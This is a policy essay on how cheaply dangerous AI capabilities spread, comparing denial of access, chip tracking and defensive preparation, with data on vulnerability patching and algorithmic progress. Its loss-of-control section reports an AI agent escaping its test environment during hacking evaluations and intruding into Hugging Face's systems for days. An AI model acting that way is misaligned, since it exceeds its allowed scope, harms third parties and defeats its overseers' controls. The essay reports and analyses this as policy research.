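In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) describes several ways a dangerous model could escape rules triggered by large amounts of compute. It could be small, open-weight, hidden from regulators or trained across scattered computers. Someone could also make an existing model more capable. Below a compute threshold, the developer usually decides alone whether a model is safe to release.

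*Small models, big threats* (2026) shows one way to track the spread of cheap capability. For each of several scores on a public leaderboard, it records the 25th-percentile size of the models that had beaten that score by a given date. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. A regulator could do the same with a test of hacking or virology, although size is only a rough guide to what a model costs to run.

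The price of a model may still be the wrong price to track. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that an AI system's military importance depends on whether it lowers the cost of destroying an opponent's most valuable assets. Cheap drones with fairly simple models can destroy tanks and aircraft that cost far more, and the compute behind those models is irrelevant. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* (Choussat, 2026) notes that drones can already navigate indoors, track people and deliver a lethal payload. For such weapons, a government would learn more from tracking the price of the complete drone than that of the model inside it.

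### Why enforcement gets harder

An actor that can afford a capability may not want it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a framework published by the research organisation RAND in August, assumes that actors compare a capability's value to them with the cost of acquiring it. An actor has a reason to seek the capability once its value exceeds its cost, so more actors have a reason to seek it as the cost falls.

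The authorities tolerate access for some of these actors and try to exclude the rest. If the number they tolerate stays about the same, the number they have to exclude grows every year, and so does the work of excluding them. That work may eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain, so the controls can weaken even if nobody relaxes the rules.

Export controls and rules on renting cloud computing raise the cost of acquiring a capability. Suppose a capability costs $1 million, and three groups value it at $500,000, $1.2 million and $50 million. A control that raises the cost to $1.5 million stops only the second group, because the first already found it too expensive and the third will still pay. If the cost then falls by two-thirds, to $500,000, the second group will pay for it again, and any further drop would bring in the first.

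The numbers in the earlier table can be used to estimate roughly how much time this gains. Suppose every actor who can afford the capability wants it, and a government tolerates 15 of them and can hold back another 100. It has to hold back 30 in year two and 120 in year three, which exceeds its capacity, so the controls fail. A measure that doubles the cost of acquisition would halve the number of actors at any given time, but prices that fall threefold a year would offset the increase in less than eight months. Doubling the government's capacity, to 200 actors, would delay the failure by about seven months.

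Sytsma doesn't treat failure as inevitable, because it requires three conditions to hold at once and policy can influence two of them. Sytsma recommends raising acquisition costs and using enforcement methods whose own costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. He also recommends using the time gained to protect the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models are widespread.

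DNA synthesis is a good example of such an input. A person with a capable model may still have to order genetic material. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Watching a few suppliers is much easier than watching everyone who has downloaded a model. Stolen passwords and unpatched software are not scarce in the same way, so this part of the plan looks stronger for biology than for hacking.

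### The proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for denying dangerous AI to small actors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, where Choussat works. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper proposes deterrence for rival great powers and nonproliferation for "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states).

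They would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider restriction debatable. They would limit access only if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

Hendrycks and colleagues put biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in that last group. An engineered virus can spread much faster than anyone can develop a treatment. Power and water companies often leave known software flaws open for years because they can't interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business. A web browser that gets frequent updates is easier to protect.

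Their plan to restrict access covers chips, weights and customers.

Sellers of advanced AI chips would need licences naming the buyer, and buyers would have to report reselling or moving the chips. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if they crossed a forbidden border or their authorisation lapsed.

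Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their model weights against well-funded terrorists and against insiders who want to release them for ideological reasons. They don't think companies can realistically keep out the best government spies, and they fear that trying would drive away foreign researchers. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

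Developers would train models offered over the internet to refuse dangerous requests, and would filter the models' inputs and outputs. Virologists could still get access by passing identity checks, known as know-your-customer checks. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if somebody used their model to cause great harm.

Chip tracking seems the weakest of these measures against small actors. Hendrycks and colleagues defend it by citing a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance. But a group that wants last year's capability can reach it with less compute by using newer methods, or download a finished model. Toner calls export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, though she thinks they could limit who builds a world-class cluster.

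The ban on open virologist models fits the threat much better. It depends on what a model can do, so it would still apply after the training price had fallen by 99%. It would also have applied early, because some systems without safeguards already beat experts on several virology tests when the paper came out. But it would be hard to get every capable developer in every country to obey, and the number of such developers keeps growing as training gets cheaper.

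### Surveillance and state power

Toner objects that denying people a capability becomes more invasive as the capability gets cheaper. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Bostrom considers an extreme version of this approach, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when they see something suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and suppress unpopular ways of life, and he doesn't say whether it would be worth it. But he points out that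 a government would need time to build it, and that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. One compromise is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off, although he concedes that this too would make oppression more likely.

The narrower proposals need nothing like this at first. Identity checks for people who want a model's help with dangerous viruses resemble the checks that biology suppliers already make. Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer liability to licensing, partly because most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up with good practice. But Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments would stop at such measures. They argue that seriously enforcing denial of access would require restrictions on open-weight models and even on paid access to capable ones. They ask supporters to state in advance whether they would accept a requirement that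 every new model be approved, or limits on researchers' travel.

The virologist ban is a partial answer, since it is limited to one catastrophic ability. Chip tracking has no equally natural limit, because the smallest amount of hardware worth tracking shrinks every year.

Denying a capability to some actors also leaves power with whoever still has it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they oppose a monopoly, and they reject a US project to build superintelligence first and dominate everyone else because rivals would probably sabotage it. Under their plan, several major states would keep advanced AI and only rogue actors would lose access. This protects the balance between great powers but does little for citizens who fear their own government.

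Choussat accepts that the state would hold a great deal of power, as it already does with nuclear weapons. He would spread control of an AI project over a long chain of command so that no small group could use it alone. This works only while the people in the chain can refuse an order, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to weaken that check by taking over the jobs of the people in the chain.

### How long denial can last

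Nuclear controls have lasted for decades, but under easier conditions. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that a nuclear programme needs billions of dollars and large enrichment plants, whereas AI costs less and is getting cheaper, and anyone can copy the weights instantly. Its claim that AI development is fundamentally unverifiable is too strong for today's largest training runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide, but about right for a small model that runs on a few chips.

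Kapoor and Narayanan think denying access can delay the spread of capability by at most a few months, because widely available models are already so close to the frontier. They also call this approach brittle, because if governments rely on it alone, a single breakthrough in cheap training could give everyone access at once.

Choussat agrees that export controls and secrecy only delay the spread, because other researchers will eventually find the same methods. He thinks a permanent solution needs active enforcement against countries that refuse to cooperate. He hopes the United States and China would enforce it together, as the United States and the Soviet Union worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither wants terrorists to have such weapons. He also thinks human inspectors could verify an international agreement. That is plausible for large data centres, but there are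 too many homes and other small sites for inspectors to check them all.

Temporary denial has much wider support. Toner rejects denial as a long-term strategy but favours limited efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous capability while society becomes more resilient. In the example with 405 actors, a one-year delay would leave 135 of them with the capability in year four and cut the chance of misuse from 33% to about 13%. The chance would return to 33% by year five unless somebody had used the extra year to make the capability less dangerous.

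## The case for using the frontier's lead to prepare defences

An extra year before a capability becomes cheap helps only if somebody uses it to build defences. Supporters of preparation think this work matters more than the delay itself. They watch the largest developers to learn which capabilities will soon be cheap, and aim to have defences ready before the price falls.

Toner shares most of the worries of counterproliferation's supporters, including that a single AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or millions. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must keep models that could assist such an attack out of reach indefinitely. She expects a permanent ban to fail because work that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

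Many supporters of open-source AI argue only that a ban would fail. Toner thinks this is a mistake, because that argument doesn't make a power grid any safer. If attackers are going to get the capability anyway, somebody has to make the grid harder to attack and quicker to repair.

### What the buffer is for

An adaptation buffer usually starts when a frontier model first shows a dangerous capability, but a good forecast can start it earlier. OpenAI's safety report for Deep Research, an AI research tool, described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded in 2025 that the buffer for that capability had already begun. She would lengthen buffers through earlier forecasts and limited delays before a capability becomes widely available. For forecasting, she favours trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making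 a weapon.

For cyber attacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Her ideas for biology include vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch. Many of them involve no AI. Some people hope that the newest model will always protect against older ones, for example by designing a vaccine for a virus that last year's model helped create. Toner expects this to work in some cases, but somebody would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine.

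For a software flaw, the buffer is long enough if

time to find + verify + fix + install < lag + any added delay + early warning.

If defenders meet this condition for every flaw that a frontier model can find, attackers who later get an equally good model will find nothing left to exploit.

Kapoor applies similar reasoning to competition between countries. A criminal's ability to break into a hospital's network depends on how capable the criminal's model is, not on how far ahead the best American model is. A national lead protects the hospital only if somebody uses it to find and fix the hospital's weaknesses.

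### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to look for such defences. It divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the last three. Climate policy makes the same distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

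The cyber examples below come from Bernardi and colleagues. The biological ones are mostly Toner's, sorted into the same stages, with an outbreak as the initial harm.

| Stage | Attack on critical infrastructure | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the dangerous use | Countries agree to track down and prosecute attackers | Suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend against the initial harm | Operators use AI to find and patch flaws first | Monitoring catches early cases, and workers have protective equipment |
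| Remedy the wider damage | Hospitals have backup power, and engineers practise restarting the grid | Factories rapidly scale up vaccines and treatments |

Bernardi and colleagues don't estimate how well any of these defences would work, but the earlier example can illustrate how much they could help. It had 405 actors and a 33% chance of at least one misuse. If defences stop nine attacks in ten, the chance of at least one successful attack falls to about 4%. But the number of actors triples every year, so the chance would return to 33% in about 2.1 years if the defences stayed the same.

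Defence has one advantage over policing as the number of actors grows. Writing a patch takes the same work whether it keeps out ten attackers or ten thousand, while an agency that tries to deny access has to deal with each new actor.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting: to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Adaptation can be very slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. To identify risks sooner, Bernardi and colleagues recommend testing models before release, and they note that reports on computing use and a register of large training runs can show where new capabilities are likely to appear. A government that wants to prepare for cheap capabilities therefore still has to watch the largest developers.

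### Should resilience replace nonproliferation?

Toner and Bernardi et al. see a place for both resilience and restrictions on access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead tell policymakers to reject nonproliferation. They argue that a model often lacks the information needed to identify a harmful request. Someone who asks for a persuasive email, for instance, could want it for marketing or for stealing passwords. Spam filters and browser warnings can stop the theft regardless of who wrote the email or which model they used.

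Supporters of preparing defences call denial brittle because either a leak or cheaper training would defeat a single chokepoint. Restrictions would also leave more of the economy using the same few models, so a weakness in one of them would affect many products. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in a 2026 piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They think extraordinary measures need a stronger justification when investment in resilience could address the same risk.

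The best evidence for preparing defences is the history of computer security. When worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, released patches faster, and paid outsiders to report flaws. Anyone has been able to download automated tools for years that find flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems being tested.

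This is good evidence that powerful hacking tools can spread without lasting disaster. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and government help might have reduced the harm. This time, Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

Their position has also become less absolute. In their reply to Thompson, they accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. This brings them close to Toner's view, although they are more doubtful that restrictions can gain much time.

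They also explain why governments neglect resilience. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but resilience requires legislators to fund it, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to change how they work. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* similarly criticises the US government for putting more effort in mid-2026 into restricting models than into helping critical infrastructure defend itself.

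Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models. The company tried to use commercial frontier models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

### Is the buffer long enough?

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a real test of an adaptation buffer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, but withheld it from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

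Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives the results as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
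| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Human review is the slowest step before patching. Even if the security firms did all their reviewing so far in the seven months after Glasswing began, they would need more than two years to review the rest at that pace.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes. Garrity used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. Neither count covers what partners such as Cloudflare fix in their own systems, so both understate the project's benefits.

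Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to dismiss. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. In May, several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Newsletter #017* (2026), Gascón writes that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security operations for almost three weeks in the autumn to give people a rest. Unpaid volunteers do most of that community's work on security flaws.

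A patch protects only those who install it. Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) gives median patching times of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have used and 107 days for others. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos. Together with the 107 days, that makes 121 days, or about four months. Open-weight models trail the frontier on hacking tests by four to seven months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so patching would take about as long as the shortest estimated lag.

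At the low end of that range, half of these flaws would still be open when the buffer ended, even if Anthropic had found and reported them on the first day. The calculation probably underestimates patching time, because the average leaves out flaws nobody has fixed yet. But the installation figures use data from February 2026, and organisations may have become faster at installing patches since then.

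Patching can also help attackers, because a published fix shows them where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn these clues into working attacks. A large number of patches could therefore leave organisations that are slow to install them worse off than before. However, the feared increase in AI attacks had not clearly arrived by the autumn. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked.

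Supporters of preparation can reply that Glasswing shows what happens when defenders get a model without enough people to act on its findings. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare this to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus out for two years but didn't give enough of its elderly population effective vaccines, and many people died when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to start by helping the most important defenders, such as water and power services. They also propose funding work to turn frontier models into tools that a water company can use, and sending engineers to help install them.

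Some evidence suggests that money and staff would help. Companies using a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, much faster than the open-source projects, largely because they were fixing their own code. Other defences don't depend on finding the flaw first. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful, and a hospital with backup power can keep working after an attack on the grid.

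The frontier's lead currently looks too short to repair most software but could be long enough to protect a limited number of essential systems. In biology, building vaccine factories and developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs could take years, so governments would have to start on the basis of a forecast, well before a frontier model shows the dangerous capability.

### If attack is easier than defence

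More time helps less if attackers have a lasting advantage. An attacker may need only one open flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, is more hopeful. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

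Delangue has a point about software. A developer can fix a flaw once and send the correction to every user, and can use AI to check new code before releasing it. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually, though it considers the present risky because AI finds flaws faster than people fix them. Papadatos's objection is strongest for organisations that can't update quickly, such as a hospital with old equipment it can't switch off.

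The human body can't be patched like software, so if someone releases a virus that spreads faster than doctors can respond, a better AI model in a laboratory may come too late. Kapoor and Narayanan favour screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials to stop some attacks before anyone is infected.

This works while those inputs remain hard to get. If a weapon became as easy to make as Bostrom's imagined bomb, and no defence worked against it, preparation would help little and the case for denying access would be much stronger. Toner does not promise that her approach will prevent catastrophe, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years.

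### If the danger is loss of control

Toner limits her argument to misuse. People have a lot of experience adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that they could adapt to such machines.

Defenders may also have no time to prepare, because a frontier developer's own system can cause harm as soon as the developer runs it, before the capability spreads to criminals. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was OpenAI's. According to Aspen Digital, it escaped the test environment while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, and it spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Defenders who had planned around a lag of several months would have been unprepared.

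Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defences against human attackers also work against a misaligned AI system, since a well-protected network is harder for any intruder to enter. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. They also expect organisations to try AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. The Hugging Face incident also poses a problem for their argument, because the agent caused harm during a test, before OpenAI had given it any important work.

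Adaptation can help more if people lose control of AI gradually. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies and governments handing one decision after another to AI because it seems more efficient, until nobody can effectively supervise the results. Governments would have time to require human approval for the most serious decisions, protect employees who report problems, and remove AI systems that perform badly.

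Some measures that help against misuse could make a loss of control worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open-weight models because they spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. But they concede that releasing such models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, though no one could recall the models already published.

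## How fast a given capability gets cheaper

The time available for any of these policies depends on how fast prices fall. Some researchers estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls threefold a year, while others estimate sixtyfold. The price of a $100 million capability would fall to $1 million in 4.2 years at the threefold rate, which the earlier example assumed, and in less than 14 months at the sixtyfold rate.

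The evidence is thin, but much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

### What makes the price fall

At least five changes push prices down, and they don't help everyone equally:

- Chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year since 2023 applies to anyone who can buy them.
- Better training methods let a model learn more from the same number of operations.
- Better data has the same effect. Developers now filter web text heavily, and they buy or generate examples of the tasks they care about.
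- Distillation lets a follower learn from a model that somebody else paid to develop.
- Finished models get cheaper to run. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, describe a 2019 technique called multi-query attention, which hardly changed training time but let a translation model generate text 12 times faster.

Training can also get cheaper while the number of operations stays the same. FlashAttention, a way of arranging calculations to suit a chip's memory, cut training time from 484 minutes to 320 in one of Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. That made the run about a third cheaper, but it would count the same under a rule based on the number of operations.

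Published rates of "algorithmic progress" usually leave out improvements in chips and count improvements in training methods and data together. They often include distillation too, because outsiders can't tell which models were trained on another model's outputs.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, describes two ways to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The simpler is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. The other is to assume a formula that links compute, date and performance, and fit it to a large set of models.

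Fitting a trend line to only a few models can give absurd estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a fivefold gain every month, which compounds to a gain of about 244 million times (5¹²) in a year.

Estimates from formulas are less extreme but depend on the formulas' assumptions. In 2024 Ho and colleagues used a formula to estimate that the compute needed for pre-training fell threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. The formula assumed that all developers had equally good methods and data at any given time, which Ho now calls "clearly false". Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, although a later study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated a threefold yearly fall. Both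 approaches are limited because developers seldom publish their training compute and models soon get nearly full marks on any given test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale to help researchers compare models that never took the same test. It gives several rates, all higher than threefold. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

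| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute at fixed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× (range 1.5× to 64×) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3× (2× to 40×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× or 57×, depending on the average |
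| Ho's own guess, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

Ho admits that the guess in the last row is rough and could easily change. He also points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't look nearly different enough to explain that, which suggests that much of the gain came from something other than new algorithms.

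### Catching up at 60 times a year

Scher measured how quickly others can repeat a result, not how quickly the leaders improve. A follower can skip much of the leader's exploration and may be able to train on the leader's outputs, but neither helps the leader build the next model. A forecast of how a capability spreads should therefore use a higher rate than a forecast of the frontier.

The analysis matched scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of several scores, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. By these lines, the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 a year, with a median of 16. An average weighted toward scores with better data was 57, which the title rounds to "60×".

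Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that large gains in training efficiency do happen. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

One critic objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for the result. If the first developer to reach a score uses far more compute than necessary, the next competent developer will seem to have made a huge advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reached the same band of scores as Grok 3 with far less estimated compute only about a week later, too soon for the difference to come from a newly invented tenfold improvement.

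Scher repeated the calculation without either model. The average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but noted that an average is fragile if removing two models changes it that much. The median is the better figure to use.

Other problems would remain even with perfect compute estimates. Developers increasingly tune models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models may look better than they are. Newer models also reason for longer before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to running the model.

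The two sides made surprisingly similar forecasts. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored just under 66 on the index after about 3.8×10²⁴ operations of training. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. Both expected much faster progress than threefold a year. The forecast date has passed, so anyone with a reliable compute estimate for the qualifying model that used the least compute could now check both forecasts, if they use the same version of the index.

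### How much comes from data and distillation

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments to separate the effect of better data from that of better training methods. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

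Multiplying these gains would give a factor of 44. Patel and Han compared the full 2019 package with the full 2025 package and found a gain of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Rates calculated by multiplying separate improvements may therefore be too high.

Their yearly rate is far below the others, but their experiment left out post-training, synthetic data and distillation. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, and the largest known run used tens of millions of times more. Small models may also gain more from careful filtering than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a similar rate, about 1.6-fold a year, with data and model size held fixed.

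Distillation probably explains part of the difference between these low figures and Scher's. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This reduction of more than thirtyfold excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI says distillation largely produces an access effect.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho estimates that distillation saves a follower several-fold in compute across a broad range of abilities, and much more for a narrow one. The savings shrink when the student is very small. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into several smaller ones, with these results:

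| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but scored less than half as high as R1 on the other two tests. A government that tracked only the easier test would conclude that the ability had become extremely cheap.

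Ho doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Developers with less compute still have to do their own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and frontier companies can keep their best models to themselves. But distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its use of Claude.

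### Advances that work best at large scale

There is good evidence that some of the most important improvements don't save the same proportion of compute for everyone. If every improvement did, small and large developers' budgets would stretch further by the same proportion each year.

Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of the benefit appears only with a lot of compute. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more.

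From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They put mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of a model for each token, at 7 to 11. Both are compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they examined gave less than 2 each. They then tested several techniques on two small language models:

| Technique | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
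|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network stable) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (track the order of words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks back at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The bottom two techniques hurt performance in the smaller model and had roughly no net effect in the larger one. This fits the theory, but the experiment never reached a scale at which they helped. The supposedly compute-independent techniques also helped less in the larger model, so the two categories are less distinct than their names suggest. The exact figures deserve little weight, because both attention techniques ended with a lower error than the unmodified version in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should have given them a gain of at least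 1.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the improvements that would explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern techniques from a small model one at a time and added published figures for improvements they couldn't test. Together, these accounted for a factor of less than 100.

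They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language model, at different amounts of compute. To reach a fairly poor level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a better level it needed 29 times as much. If the trend continues up to the budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360:

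- The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes 3.7.
- Everything else contributes about 2.6.

For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over the same period may be about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold hardware gain from ten years of Moore's law, with computing power doubling every two years.

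The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations and the headline figures assume that a trend continues for another five orders of magnitude. The figures also omit post-training and rely on other people's estimates for data. But the direction of the result agrees with Sanderson and colleagues' findings.

Large spenders save more from each such advance, and they are more likely to discover it, because a technique that looks useless in a small experiment may be valuable in a big one. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) discusses Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson, who worked with Sanderson on the study, replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use hundreds of advanced chips, which most outsiders don't have.

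Another possible explanation for the pattern is the leaders' spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute became scarce, they might look for methods that work well with little compute instead.

This research also changes what the historical rate implies about the price of a capability. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that when a new method's advantage grows with compute, researchers can mistake that growth for a stream of new inventions. Modern transformers seem to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs as developers make them bigger, but their advantage over earlier transformers is a constant factor of two.

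Anyone reproducing GPT-4's capabilities would have used a transformer in 2023 and would use one today, so the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't make the training run any cheaper. The historical threefold rate may therefore overstate how quickly better algorithms alone would lower the price of today's capabilities. Scher's comparisons avoid this problem because they cover recent models, so the fall they show must come mostly from newer methods, data, distillation and post-training, or from tuning to the tests.

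### Will small budgets converge on the leaders?

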